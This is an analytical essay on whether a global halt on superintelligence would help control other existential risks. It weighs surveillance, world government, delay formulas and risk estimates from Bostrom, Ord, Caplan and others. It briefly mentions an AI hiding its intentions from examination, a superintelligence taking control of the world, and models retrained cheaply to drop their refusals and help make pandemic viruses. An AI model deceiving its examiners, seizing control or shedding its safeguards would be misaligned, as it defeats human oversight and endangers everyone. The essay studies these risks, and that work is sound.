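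Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred way out is to use biotechnology to make people more intelligent. Scientists usually learn by trial and error, but the first attempt at superintelligence has to succeed because a failure might kill everyone. They hope that researchers far more able than any alive now might get it right the first time, and they think enhancing people this way would not seriously endanger the world.

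The plan would take twenty years or more if it depended on embryo selection or gene editing, since the children would have to grow up and become researchers. They would do so in a world with other existential technologies. Some might find better defences against viruses, while others might find deadlier viruses or a way to train superintelligence on a home computer. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that cleverer people would make better safety researchers, but the plan assumes that they would use their abilities mainly for safety.

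Another way out would be to study existing AI systems until people understood them well enough to design a safe one. Yudkowsky and Soares think this might help, but they expect that researchers would reach a partial understanding long before a full one, and that partial understanding would let people build much more efficient AI without making it safe.

Governments could instead set conditions for ending the halt. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal from October 2025, calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. Barnett doubts that anyone could meet a strict standard of proof within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even from close examination, so he thinks a temporary pause would tend to become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down some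 of its nuclear plants for three months, then made the shutdown part of a plan to abandon nuclear power.

### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom's remedy for technologies that would let one person kill millions is an example of coordination that might last too long. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to suspicious behavior, and the officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or send the police. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person each year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP.

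Bostrom does not say that governments should build such a surveillance system. He acknowledges that rulers could use it to protect themselves from rebellion, that an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views, and that people who knew they were being recorded might become timid and conventional. World government has a similar danger. He calls it a "single point of failure" because, if a bad ideology took hold, its adherents might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better one.

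Governments could build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it on. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and showing officials only the information they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. This is a reason to worry about a halt that follows a terrible accident, since frightened governments would design it in a hurry.

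#### Caplan's argument

The economist Bryan Caplan has studied whether a totalitarian world state could last. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's fell in less than thirteen years, and Soviet and Chinese rule became milder after Stalin and Mao died. Writing on the blog site Econlib in 2005, Caplan attributes this to the difficulty of finding successors who believe in the system. As long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from abroad or it will fall behind, and what they see there weakens their belief.

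A world state would have no freer rivals for its future leaders to compare it with. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He lowers his guess to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one. An AI treaty of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would not change the number of countries, so by these figures Caplan should worry far more about a world government than about the treaty. But he fears that a halt would lead to world government, and in a 2008 post on Econlib he warns that "overblown doomsday worries" could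 become the excuse for it.

He also thinks the chance depends on genetic technology. If parents could cheaply choose their children's personality traits, he would put the chance at 10% under heavy government regulation and 3% if parents were free to decide. Yudkowsky and Soares's way out of the halt relies on similar technology, and a government that could make its citizens cleverer might also try to make them more obedient.

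*Singleton*, an essay on the benefits and dangers of world government, says that such a government would reduce most of the large existential risks, but it also counts a stable tyranny with mass surveillance as an existential risk. This is correct if the tyranny never ends. A tyranny that fell after a thousand years would be a horror on an enormous scale, but humanity might still recover and achieve most of its potential.

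Some people doubt that any tyranny could last that long. The essay *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* argues that a ruling family's talents would usually disappear within a few generations, because children inherit their parents' traits unpredictably. A reader replied that a world government might use genetic engineering to make people docile. *Stable totalitarianism* says a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and considers this unlikely. Caplan himself says he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

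His numbers still give a sense of how much a world government would have to reduce other risks. According to AI Impacts, Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about one in thirty over the next century. If that risk stayed the same for ten centuries, it would add up to about 29%. On Caplan's figures, moving to a single government would add about 25 percentage points to the risk of a very long tyranny. So if the two outcomes were equally bad, a world government would have to prevent nearly nine-tenths of that pandemic risk to offset the added risk of tyranny. Both men are guessing, but the added risk could easily cancel out a large reduction in other risks.

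### Whether anyone could steer technology well

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about the economics of progress, argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that even a government with no wish to oppress anyone might be bad at choosing which technologies to stop. Bostrom says that effective global governance would make some of the hardest problems trivial, because it could forbid states to use a dangerous technology destructively. Tabarrok replies that governments often have the power to solve a problem and make it worse instead. Most subsidise fossil fuels and cars, for example, and few have a national carbon tax. A world government would face the same lobbies and could spread the cost of each subsidy over billions more people.

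A world authority would have to stay in power before it could do anything else. Tabarrok thinks this would give it reasons to crush dissent, hold back inventions that might enrich its opponents, and develop the weapons it denied to everyone else. Bostrom's panopticon needs AI that watches everybody, and he suggests that the authority might keep its own nuclear weapons.

A reader of Tabarrok's essay objected that Bostrom himself mentions the dangers of surveillance. He does, but this does not answer Tabarrok's point about motives. An authority created to prevent catastrophe may not keep trying to prevent it.

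His point about foresight applies to much smaller authorities too. Research on cheaper vaccines may help someone make a pathogen, and nobody working on early quantum mechanics could have predicted which of its uses would be dangerous. Controls may also restrict the wrong people. If governments banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies that wanted it for nuclear power would probably obey, but North Korea might not.

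Tabarrok worries most that regulators would delay "antidotes", the inventions that protect people from other inventions. He thinks faster progress on many fronts would make antidotes more likely to arrive in time. Suppose ten inventions remain, one of them deadly and another its antidote, and they arrive in random order. If they arrive one at a time, the antidote comes first in half of all cases. If they arrive in two batches of five, the deadly invention and its antidote arrive together in four cases out of nine, and the chance that the antidote arrives in time rises to 72%.

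This works only if every deadly invention has an antidote, and if the antidote can take effect quickly enough when both arrive at the same time. Neither is safe to assume. Mirror bacteria may have no antidote, and faster progress towards such a hazard would only make it arrive sooner.

Yudkowsky and Soares share some of Tabarrok's distrust of regulators. In *Can a technology really be stopped?* they say humanity regulates technology far too much, and that the American drug regulator seems to kill more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by stopping bad ones. They still want a ban on superintelligence because they think the danger is so much greater. This makes their case for a halt more credible, but it complicates the carry-over argument, because a successful halt would presumably give more confidence to regulators they already consider too strict with most technologies.

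### How much power a halt would need

Barnett fears that maintaining a halt for more than a few decades would require a worldwide police state. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, so he sees no physical reason why people could not eventually run an equally capable AI on an ordinary device. One estimate of the brain's computing power suggests that 10²⁴ FLOP might be enough to train such an AI, and in 2023 he put the price of that much computation at only about $1 million. Governments would have to monitor everyone once anyone could afford to break the ban. He adds that the distrust created by this surveillance might outlast the halt, as differences in political culture between eastern and western Germany have outlasted reunification.

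Barnett also suggests that a halt might never end. After centuries under a strong world government, people might come to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable, until some other disaster killed them. He does not find this especially plausible, but he mentions it partly because the people most likely to campaign for a halt are those who care most about humanity's long-term potential, which a permanent halt might destroy.

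AI Impacts thinks Barnett exaggerates how much a halt would disrupt the rest of society. It suggests that someone told in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have predicted war or dictatorship. Instead, regulations became stricter until new plants were uneconomical, and the rest of society carried on as before. (AI Impacts admits the dates are not quite fair, because 1978 is when work started on one plant and 2023 is when a different one, begun in 2013, was completed.) It also doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation, because even a police state needs an elite that believes in it.

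In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that governments already ban chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They argue that banning one more technology would add little to what governments already do. Scott Alexander wrote *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* in reply to readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, who had compared a plan for the United States and China to track the world's AI chips to an "Orwellian dystopia". He argues that the burden of tracking would fall mainly on a few large firms, which would have to admit inspectors, fill in forms and pay for tighter security.

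Their argument seems stronger for the first years of a halt. Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave anyone with fewer than 16 H100s largely alone, apart from its restrictions on research. Those restrictions are the more serious threat to liberty, since governments would interview scientists and forbid them to publish some results. Chips are also more awkward to control than uranium. Inspectors can watch a uranium plant without watching anyone who uses the electricity, but people do all sorts of lawful work on AI chips, and checking that work could expose private information.

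A halt that gave governments only modest powers over their citizens might still involve violence against other countries. Yudkowsky and Soares say that member countries might have to use military force against a government determined to build superintelligence, even at the risk of war. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

The two sides partly agree about the long run. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a ban can avoid being invasive only if it starts soon, because in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop. Barnett thinks a ban would eventually have to cover laptops. They disagree about whether restrictions on chips and research can delay this long enough for humanity to find a way out of the danger. If the restrictions fail, governments will have to choose between giving up the halt and policing ordinary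 computers.

### Narrow and general powers

A narrow halt therefore poses a fairly small threat to liberty at first, but it also gives little direct protection against other technologies. Governments could extend it in two different ways.

| System | Whom it watches | Danger to liberty | Other hazards it could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI treaty alone | Chip makers, owners of large clusters and AI researchers | Small at first, larger if AI becomes easy to build | Almost none directly |
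| Separate treaties for other technologies | Suppliers and laboratories in each field | Moderate, with the power divided among several bodies | Those that need scarce materials, machines or skills |
| General surveillance under a strong world government | Everyone | Very large | Most, but not mistakes that everyone shares |

The separate treaties look like the best trade-off. An agency for DNA synthesis could copy the AI inspectors' procedures without taking over their powers or their files, so nobody would control both. Governments could also close one agency without closing the rest. Bostrom suggests starting with measures of this kind, such as tracking key biological equipment and vetting people who work in certain laboratories. Tabarrok accepts that moderate oversight of especially risky technologies could do some good, and says that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons.

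Citizens would also keep a protection that world government might remove. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people can now escape bad policies by "voting with their feet", or moving to another country. A scientist who disliked her government's rules on virus research could still move to a country with different ones. But someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus could do the same. So a treaty on an existential technology has to prevent people from escaping its rules by moving, even if they can still move to escape other laws.

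Separate treaties would still not protect anyone from a weapon that a single person could make with household materials. Bostrom thinks only surveillance of individuals could do that, and he warns that the system would take years to build. Governments that refused to build it in advance would avoid the danger that their own officials could misuse it, but they would be unprepared if such a weapon appeared, which may never happen.

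## How risk adds up during a halt, and whether superintelligence would end it

A weapon that one person could make at home is far more likely to appear during a thousand-year halt than during a twenty-year one. A longer halt prolongs humanity's exposure to the other hazards, but it also gives researchers more time to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Several writers have tried to work out when waiting stops being worth the risk.

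### State risks and step risks

A state risk, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a risk that accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a given condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of a large asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect it. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to almost 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

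A step risk is a risk humanity takes by making a particular transition, such as building superintelligence. Its size doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no general reason to hurry or to wait. The case for waiting depends on whether people would be better prepared later.

Someone who lives below a volcano faces a state risk. If the only road out crosses a minefield, leaving is a step risk. She can wait for engineers to clear the mines, but the volcano may erupt before they finish. People who see superintelligence as the way out of danger think humanity would be in much the same position during a halt.

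Some technologies bring both kinds of risk. In 1942, physicists worried about a step risk, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. After the first bomb exploded without doing so, humanity still faced a state risk, the danger of nuclear war every year. A discovery that made deadly viruses easy to build would also create a state risk, which would last until people had a defence.

### Which danger to face first

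In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that, other things being equal, humanity should develop superintelligence before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, if it is going to develop both. A superintelligence whose goal was to protect people could deal with dangerous nanotechnology, but surviving nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

For example, suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, and nanotechnology has a 10% chance unless a friendly superintelligence prevents it. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers, and its chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

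But researchers might use the extra time to make superintelligence safer. If they cut its risk to 5%, humanity's chance of survival with nanotechnology arriving first would be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. People who support a halt are betting on this kind of improvement, because a halt lets the other technologies arrive first.

Bostrom took the value of extra time seriously. He judged that the state risks of life before superintelligence were low compared with the step risk of building it, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on his book. The notes give a reason for doubt in the "Great Filter", which is whatever has stopped other planets from producing civilisations that visibly spread through space. If the filter still lies ahead of us, unfriendly AI is a poor candidate, because an AI that had destroyed its makers could still spread. Some other hazard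 would then have to be deadlier than Bostrom assumed. But the filter may lie behind us. If life hardly ever begins, for instance, the absence of visible civilisations is no evidence about humanity's future.

### How large the other risks are

The best-known estimates come from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. For the following hundred years, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. He gave 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all other natural hazards together. If these risks are independent, they add up to almost 9%, compared with his 10% for unaligned AI.

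In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) estimated the chance that various hazards would cause human extinction by 2100. The typical specialist gave 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war, while the typical superforecaster gave 0.01% and 0.074%. Months of argument between the two groups did little to narrow the gap.

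Both groups thought AI was more dangerous than either of these hazards. The specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Counting only AI and these two hazards, a perfect halt would remove roughly two-thirds of the risk the specialists estimated and about four-fifths of the risk the superforecasters estimated. On Ord's figures, it would remove a little more than half of the total risk.

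These estimates are several years old, and the tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT. In a 2024 talk, Ord said he thought the danger from climate change had fallen since his book and the danger from nuclear war had risen. His figures also don't describe a world that has halted AI. In such a world, AI might do less to help people make new weapons, which would lower the other risks, but no superintelligence would arrive partway through the century to protect people from those risks.

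### How long a delay is worth

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) builds on Ord's figures. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would reduce this by about one percentage point. The state risks from nature, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. If these were the only other dangers, he thought humanity could safely wait a thousand years.

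New technologies make the comparison much closer. McAleese treats engineered pandemics and Ord's other large human-made risks as step risks. Together they total about 8% over the century, or almost 0.09% a year if spread evenly. A year of research would still remove about eleven times that much risk from AI, but he expects the easiest research to come first. At some point, another year would remove less risk from AI than it added from other technologies, so he advises against waiting hundreds or thousands of years.

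He says that his estimates need only be within a factor of ten of the truth, because the risks differ so much in size. That is reasonable when one estimate is 300 times the other, but less reassuring when it is only eleven times the other, since tenfold errors in both estimates could easily reverse the answer.

A simple formula makes it easier to see what matters. Let *r* be the yearly risk from everything except superintelligence, *T* the number of years that humanity waits, and *a* the risk when it finally builds superintelligence. Then humanity's chance of survival is:

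(1 − r)ᵀ × (1 − a)

Suppose superintelligence built today has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, and a halt would let researchers cut this to 5%. Building it today gives an 80% chance of survival. Waiting T years, with an annual extinction risk r from other causes, gives a (1 − r)ᵀ × 95% chance. The delay is worthwhile if (1 − r)ᵀ is more than 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.842, so humanity can accept nearly a 16% chance that something else destroys it during the halt.

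The table shows how long that takes. The last three rows use averages from the estimates above, and the forecasters' rows include only nuclear war and engineered pathogens.

| Source of the yearly risk | Yearly risk (r) | Longest worthwhile delay | If carry-over halves r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, high | 1% | 17 years | 34 years |
| Invented, low | 0.1% | 172 years | 344 years |
| Ord, all hazards except AI | 0.09% | 190 years | 380 years |
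| Specialists | 0.02% | 860 years | 1,700 years |
| Superforecasters | 0.001% | 16,000 years | 32,000 years |

The rows differ enormously, and no one can seriously predict the risk for the next 16,000 years. But the last column shows how much the carry-over argument matters on these assumptions. If success with AI enabled governments to halve the other risks, humanity could wait twice as long before reaching the same total risk.

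The formula is also sensitive to how much the research reduces the risk from superintelligence. If the halt lowered that risk from 20% to only 15%, the longest worthwhile delay at a yearly risk of 0.1% would fall from 172 years to 61.

#### The best time to stop waiting

The longest worthwhile delay, 172 years, leaves humanity no better off than if it had never waited, so the best delay is shorter. According to *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year of safety research raises its chance of surviving the transition by a larger proportion than that year's other dangers reduce its chance of surviving until then.

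In the post's example, the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by 10% of its current value each year, while the background risk is 0.1% a year. The best time to build superintelligence is when its risk has fallen to about 1%. That takes 30 years, and humanity's overall chance of survival is 96%. If the background risk is 1% a year, the best delay is only eight years. Superintelligence still has a 9% chance of destroying humanity at that point, and the overall chance of survival is 84%.

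Halving the background risk from 0.1% to 0.05% lengthens the best delay only from 30 years to 37, but it cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 3.9% to 2.3%. On these numbers, better control of other technologies would mainly make the wait safer and wouldn't justify waiting much longer.

The post also shows why some governments might end a halt too early. A government cares about its own survival as well as humanity's, and it can be destroyed in a war that most people survive. If it put its yearly risk of being destroyed at 1%, it would be willing to build superintelligence at a 9% risk, even though humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1%. A new safety technique that lowered the risk to 9% could then do harm, because the government would stop waiting.

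This assumes that safety research keeps making progress during the halt. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban or monitor much AI research, and researchers would have no new, more advanced systems to study. If progress stopped when the risk was still 15%, waiting longer would only add to the danger.

### Whether the yearly risk would stay the same

The formula treats *r* as constant, but dangerous technologies and defences against them will both change. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) lets the risk vary, and in its simplest model the risk depends only on the level of technology. For example, people might know how to make a deadly virus at one level and a vaccine for it only at a higher one.

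They add up the risk over all future time to get a total, *X*. The chance that humanity survives forever is e⁻ˣ, which is zero if the total is infinite. Faster progress can reduce the total because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level.

Suppose humanity needs 100 years to get through a dangerous period with a risk of 0.5% a year, and is safe afterwards. The yearly risks add up to 0.5, which gives about a 61% chance of survival. If technology advances twice as fast and the yearly risk stays the same, the period lasts 50 years, the total is 0.25, and the chance of survival rises to 78%. But if technology stops for good at a level where there is any yearly risk at all, the total grows without limit and something eventually destroys humanity.

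Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other mechanism is wealth. Richer people gain less from a little extra consumption and have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The risk may therefore rise at first and then fall. They call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists have used for inequality. In the abstract of a December 2025 version, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive "and may easily be high". They add that below this rate, people do not have to choose between consumption and safety.

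This is mostly an argument against stopping all technological progress, rather than against halting AI alone. In the abstract of an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit the claim to a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technologies alike. A halt would stop only the most advanced AI, and people could still improve vaccines and air filters. Total stagnation is fatal in their model because nobody ever invents a defence. A permanent halt on AI would be fatal for the same reason only if the necessary defences could not be developed without superintelligence.

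Their result also depends on good policy. In one of their examples, safety policy improves on a fixed schedule however fast technology advances. Speeding up technology can then turn a finite total risk into an infinite one, because the dangers grow faster than the policy improves. That example seems fairly realistic for treaties. Diplomats have been discussing how to verify the ban on biological weapons since the 1990s, and biology has kept advancing in the meantime.

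*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) adds that a lack of coordination could prevent the extra spending on safety altogether, because each country might be rich enough to want protection but still leave the others to pay for it. The carry-over argument matters in this model because a world that had learned to coordinate by halting AI would be more likely to reach the safer part of the curve as it grew richer.

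Speed may make no difference to step risks. If each dangerous experiment has a fixed chance of disaster, doing the same experiments sooner only brings the danger forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that running several at once may be riskier than running them in sequence, in which case faster progress can add to the total risk. According to a passage from the newer paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), permanent stagnation can reduce this kind of risk by avoiding advanced experiments altogether. A permanent halt to superintelligence would avoid the experiments needed to build it, but laboratories would continue to work on viruses.

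#### Whether AI would make biology more dangerous first

The forum post *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that building superintelligence quickly, which some people want as protection against engineered viruses, would raise that risk before lowering it. The post says that in 2026 even a malicious scientist at the frontier of biology could not make a virus that killed everyone, because nobody understands enough biology, but that humanity probably will within a hundred years. If AI packed a century of progress into a decade, the scientist could make the virus by 2036, even if every AI system refused to help him directly.

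If this is right, the simple formula understates the case for a halt, because it assumes that humanity could build superintelligence today. In reality, some dangerous years of rapid progress would come first. Suppose a race to superintelligence took ten years, with a yearly risk of 1% from engineered viruses and other hazards, and the AI itself then had a 20% chance of destroying humanity. The chance of survival would be 0.99¹⁰ × 0.8, or 72%. A halt that held the yearly risk at 0.1% and cut the AI risk to 5% would give better odds than the race for up to 272 years, compared with 172 under the simple formula.

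A reader objected that the post assumes AI will speed up biology but not the work of managing its dangers. Another reader hoped that defenders would get ahead, as they may in computer security, but people can't upgrade their immune systems as quickly as their software. A third reader thought that some governments had probably been able to make a world-ending pathogen for decades but had no reason to do it. If so, the yearly risk is already above zero, and a halt would not hold it at its current level.

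A more practical reply was that governments can steer AI as well as speed it up or slow it down, for instance by training it to detect new pathogens. A halted world could do this if its treaty allowed specialised models, as Scher and colleagues' draft does. Defenders could then use AI while general progress in AI remained halted.

The post also raises a problem for people who want to hurry. A very quick jump from AI that speeds up research to superintelligence that controls everything would be the safest way through the period of biological danger, but it would leave the least time to make the superintelligence safe.

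### What waiting costs people now alive

The calculations so far cover only whether humanity survives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks instead what would be best for people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but would not be safe without it.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at a 20-year-old's death rate they would live another 1,400 years on average. Building superintelligence at once then raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would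 be 33%.

The 97% figure is more a result of averaging than a recommendation. At a risk just below 97%, nearly everyone alive would expect to die at once, in exchange for a small chance of an extremely long life. Bostrom adds several complications, including that most people would refuse such a gamble. In most of his cases, the best delay is still only a few years. It becomes long mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

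He expects safety research to progress fastest once a nearly finished system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore often favours moving quickly to that point and pausing for some months or a few years before using the system widely. Under a halt, development would instead stop well short of a dangerous system for decades. If he is right about when safety research works best, the risk from superintelligence would fall slowly during a halt, which matters even to people who care only about humanity's survival. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a mistake with the nearly finished system could kill everyone.

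The mathematician Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom does list ways a badly run pause could do harm, including by prolonging humanity's exposure to existing AI and to hazards unrelated to AI. But Bostrom says he has left out the analysis from the point of view of reducing existential risk, so his results don't show that a short delay would be best for humanity's long-term future.

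Pressure to end a halt might come from old, sick and poor people, who would have the most to gain from an early superintelligence and the least time to wait for it. The pressure would ease if ordinary medicine could slow ageing. Bostrom calculates that if the rate of age-related decline were about to drop by 90%, waiting 50 years would be no worse for people than waiting less than ten years is now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a drop is, but a halt that left medical AI in use would make it somewhat more likely.

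### What would remain after superintelligence

The delay formula stops counting risk once humanity has built superintelligence and survived. McAleese reasons that an aligned superintelligence would by definition not be a danger, and would be powerful enough to remove all other existential dangers. This reasoning holds only if the superintelligence also wants to protect people, which Cappelen and colleagues' low bar for alignment doesn't require.

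Nielsen doubts that even a helpful superintelligence would make the world safe. He argues that any system able to discover very useful truths about nature will also come across related dangerous ones. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and modern molecular biology, but it also led to nuclear weapons. An aligned system might refuse to reveal a recipe for ruin, but armies and other groups would want systems without such limits, and removing the limits may be cheap. He cites Kevin Esvelt's finding that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

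Nielsen makes the same objection to plans for increasing human intelligence, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares hope to end a halt. In his view, the danger comes from greater power over nature, whoever or whatever has it.

One of his readers replied that people could align a superintelligence to the principle of not developing technologies that human institutions cannot handle. The superintelligence would probably recognise the dangers in advance, since people have done so with mirror life. This is a good answer if every powerful AI follows the principle, or if the ones that do can stop the others. The 2026 post on biological risk similarly concludes that superintelligence could end the danger from engineered viruses only by taking control of the world. If people didn't want that, they would still need to coordinate after building superintelligence.

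The formula can include this remaining danger if we multiply by (1 − *b*), where *b* is the chance that something else destroys humanity after superintelligence arrives safely. If *b* is the same whenever humanity builds superintelligence, it doesn't affect how long a delay is worthwhile, because it reduces both sides by the same factor. But a halt might leave institutions that are still useful afterwards. If they cut *b* from 20% to 10%, the longest worthwhile delay at a yearly risk of 0.1% would grow from 172 years to about 290.

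#### Christiano's model

The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed the same problem in an online exchange with Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk. Dai had argued that philosophical mistakes could ruin the future even if people could control AI. Christiano compared these mistakes to destructive technologies, saying that if either lies ahead, humanity may be doomed unless it coordinates well, even if it learns to control AI. He thought the mechanisms for coping with the technologies could carry over to the philosophical problems.

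Christiano wanted to know how much this reduced the value of his work on controlling AI, and he offered "a very crude quantitative model". P₁ is the probability that humanity achieves good coordination before it builds AI that would be catastrophic without control, and P₂ is the probability that it does so before the next destructive technology arrives. If there is no such technology, solving AI control saves humanity whenever it fails to coordinate in time for AI, so the value of solving it is 1 − P₁. If there is one, solving AI control helps only when humanity coordinates too late for AI but in time for the next technology, so the value is P₂ − P₁.

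For example, if P₁ is 20% and P₂ is 60%, controlling AI raises the chance of survival by 80 percentage points when no other danger lies ahead and by 40 points when one does, so the later danger halves the value of controlling AI. Christiano argued that the reduction would be no more than half. This amounts to claiming that a humanity that had failed to coordinate before AI would have at least an even chance of coordinating between AI and the next catastrophe. Dai thought that this "seems really high", because Christiano had previously argued only that AI could help coordination as much as it helped people to make destructive technologies.

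A world that halts unfriendly AI has coordinated early, and Christiano's model assumes that any such world is also safe from the next technology. If a world that could halt AI had only a 60% chance of also handling the next technology, the share of worlds that survive without AI control would fall from 20% to 12%.

Dai also doubted that all hazards call for the same kind of coordination. Nearly everyone, including most AI systems with bad goals, has a reason to prevent a technology that would destroy them. But when careful parties stop to think through a philosophical problem, a careless one can gain by pressing ahead. Weapons differ in the same way. Governments that sign a treaty against mirror life give up something that could kill them too, but under a treaty against a safe first strike, each has to trust that a rival will give up an advantage. If AI would kill whoever built it, as Yudkowsky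 and Soares think, cooperation on AI may carry over better to mirror life than to the first strike.

#### Protection without superintelligence

Humanity may not need superintelligence to reduce the other risks. In a 2020 report on AI and human extinction, Andrew Critch and David Krueger used the term "existential safety systems", which fits any system built to protect humanity from such risks. During a halt, governments could try to build such systems with weaker AI, for instance to look for new pathogens in sewage, and could add ordinary defences such as masks and air filters. Each of these would lower the yearly risk without requiring superintelligence.

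For a halt as long as the one Cappelen and colleagues want, humanity would have to greatly lower the yearly risk from everything other than AI. For a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years, that risk would have to average about 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The superforecasters' figures suggest that the risk from nuclear war and engineered pathogens is already about that low, but Ord's figures imply that the total risk from all non-AI hazards is about ninety times that level.
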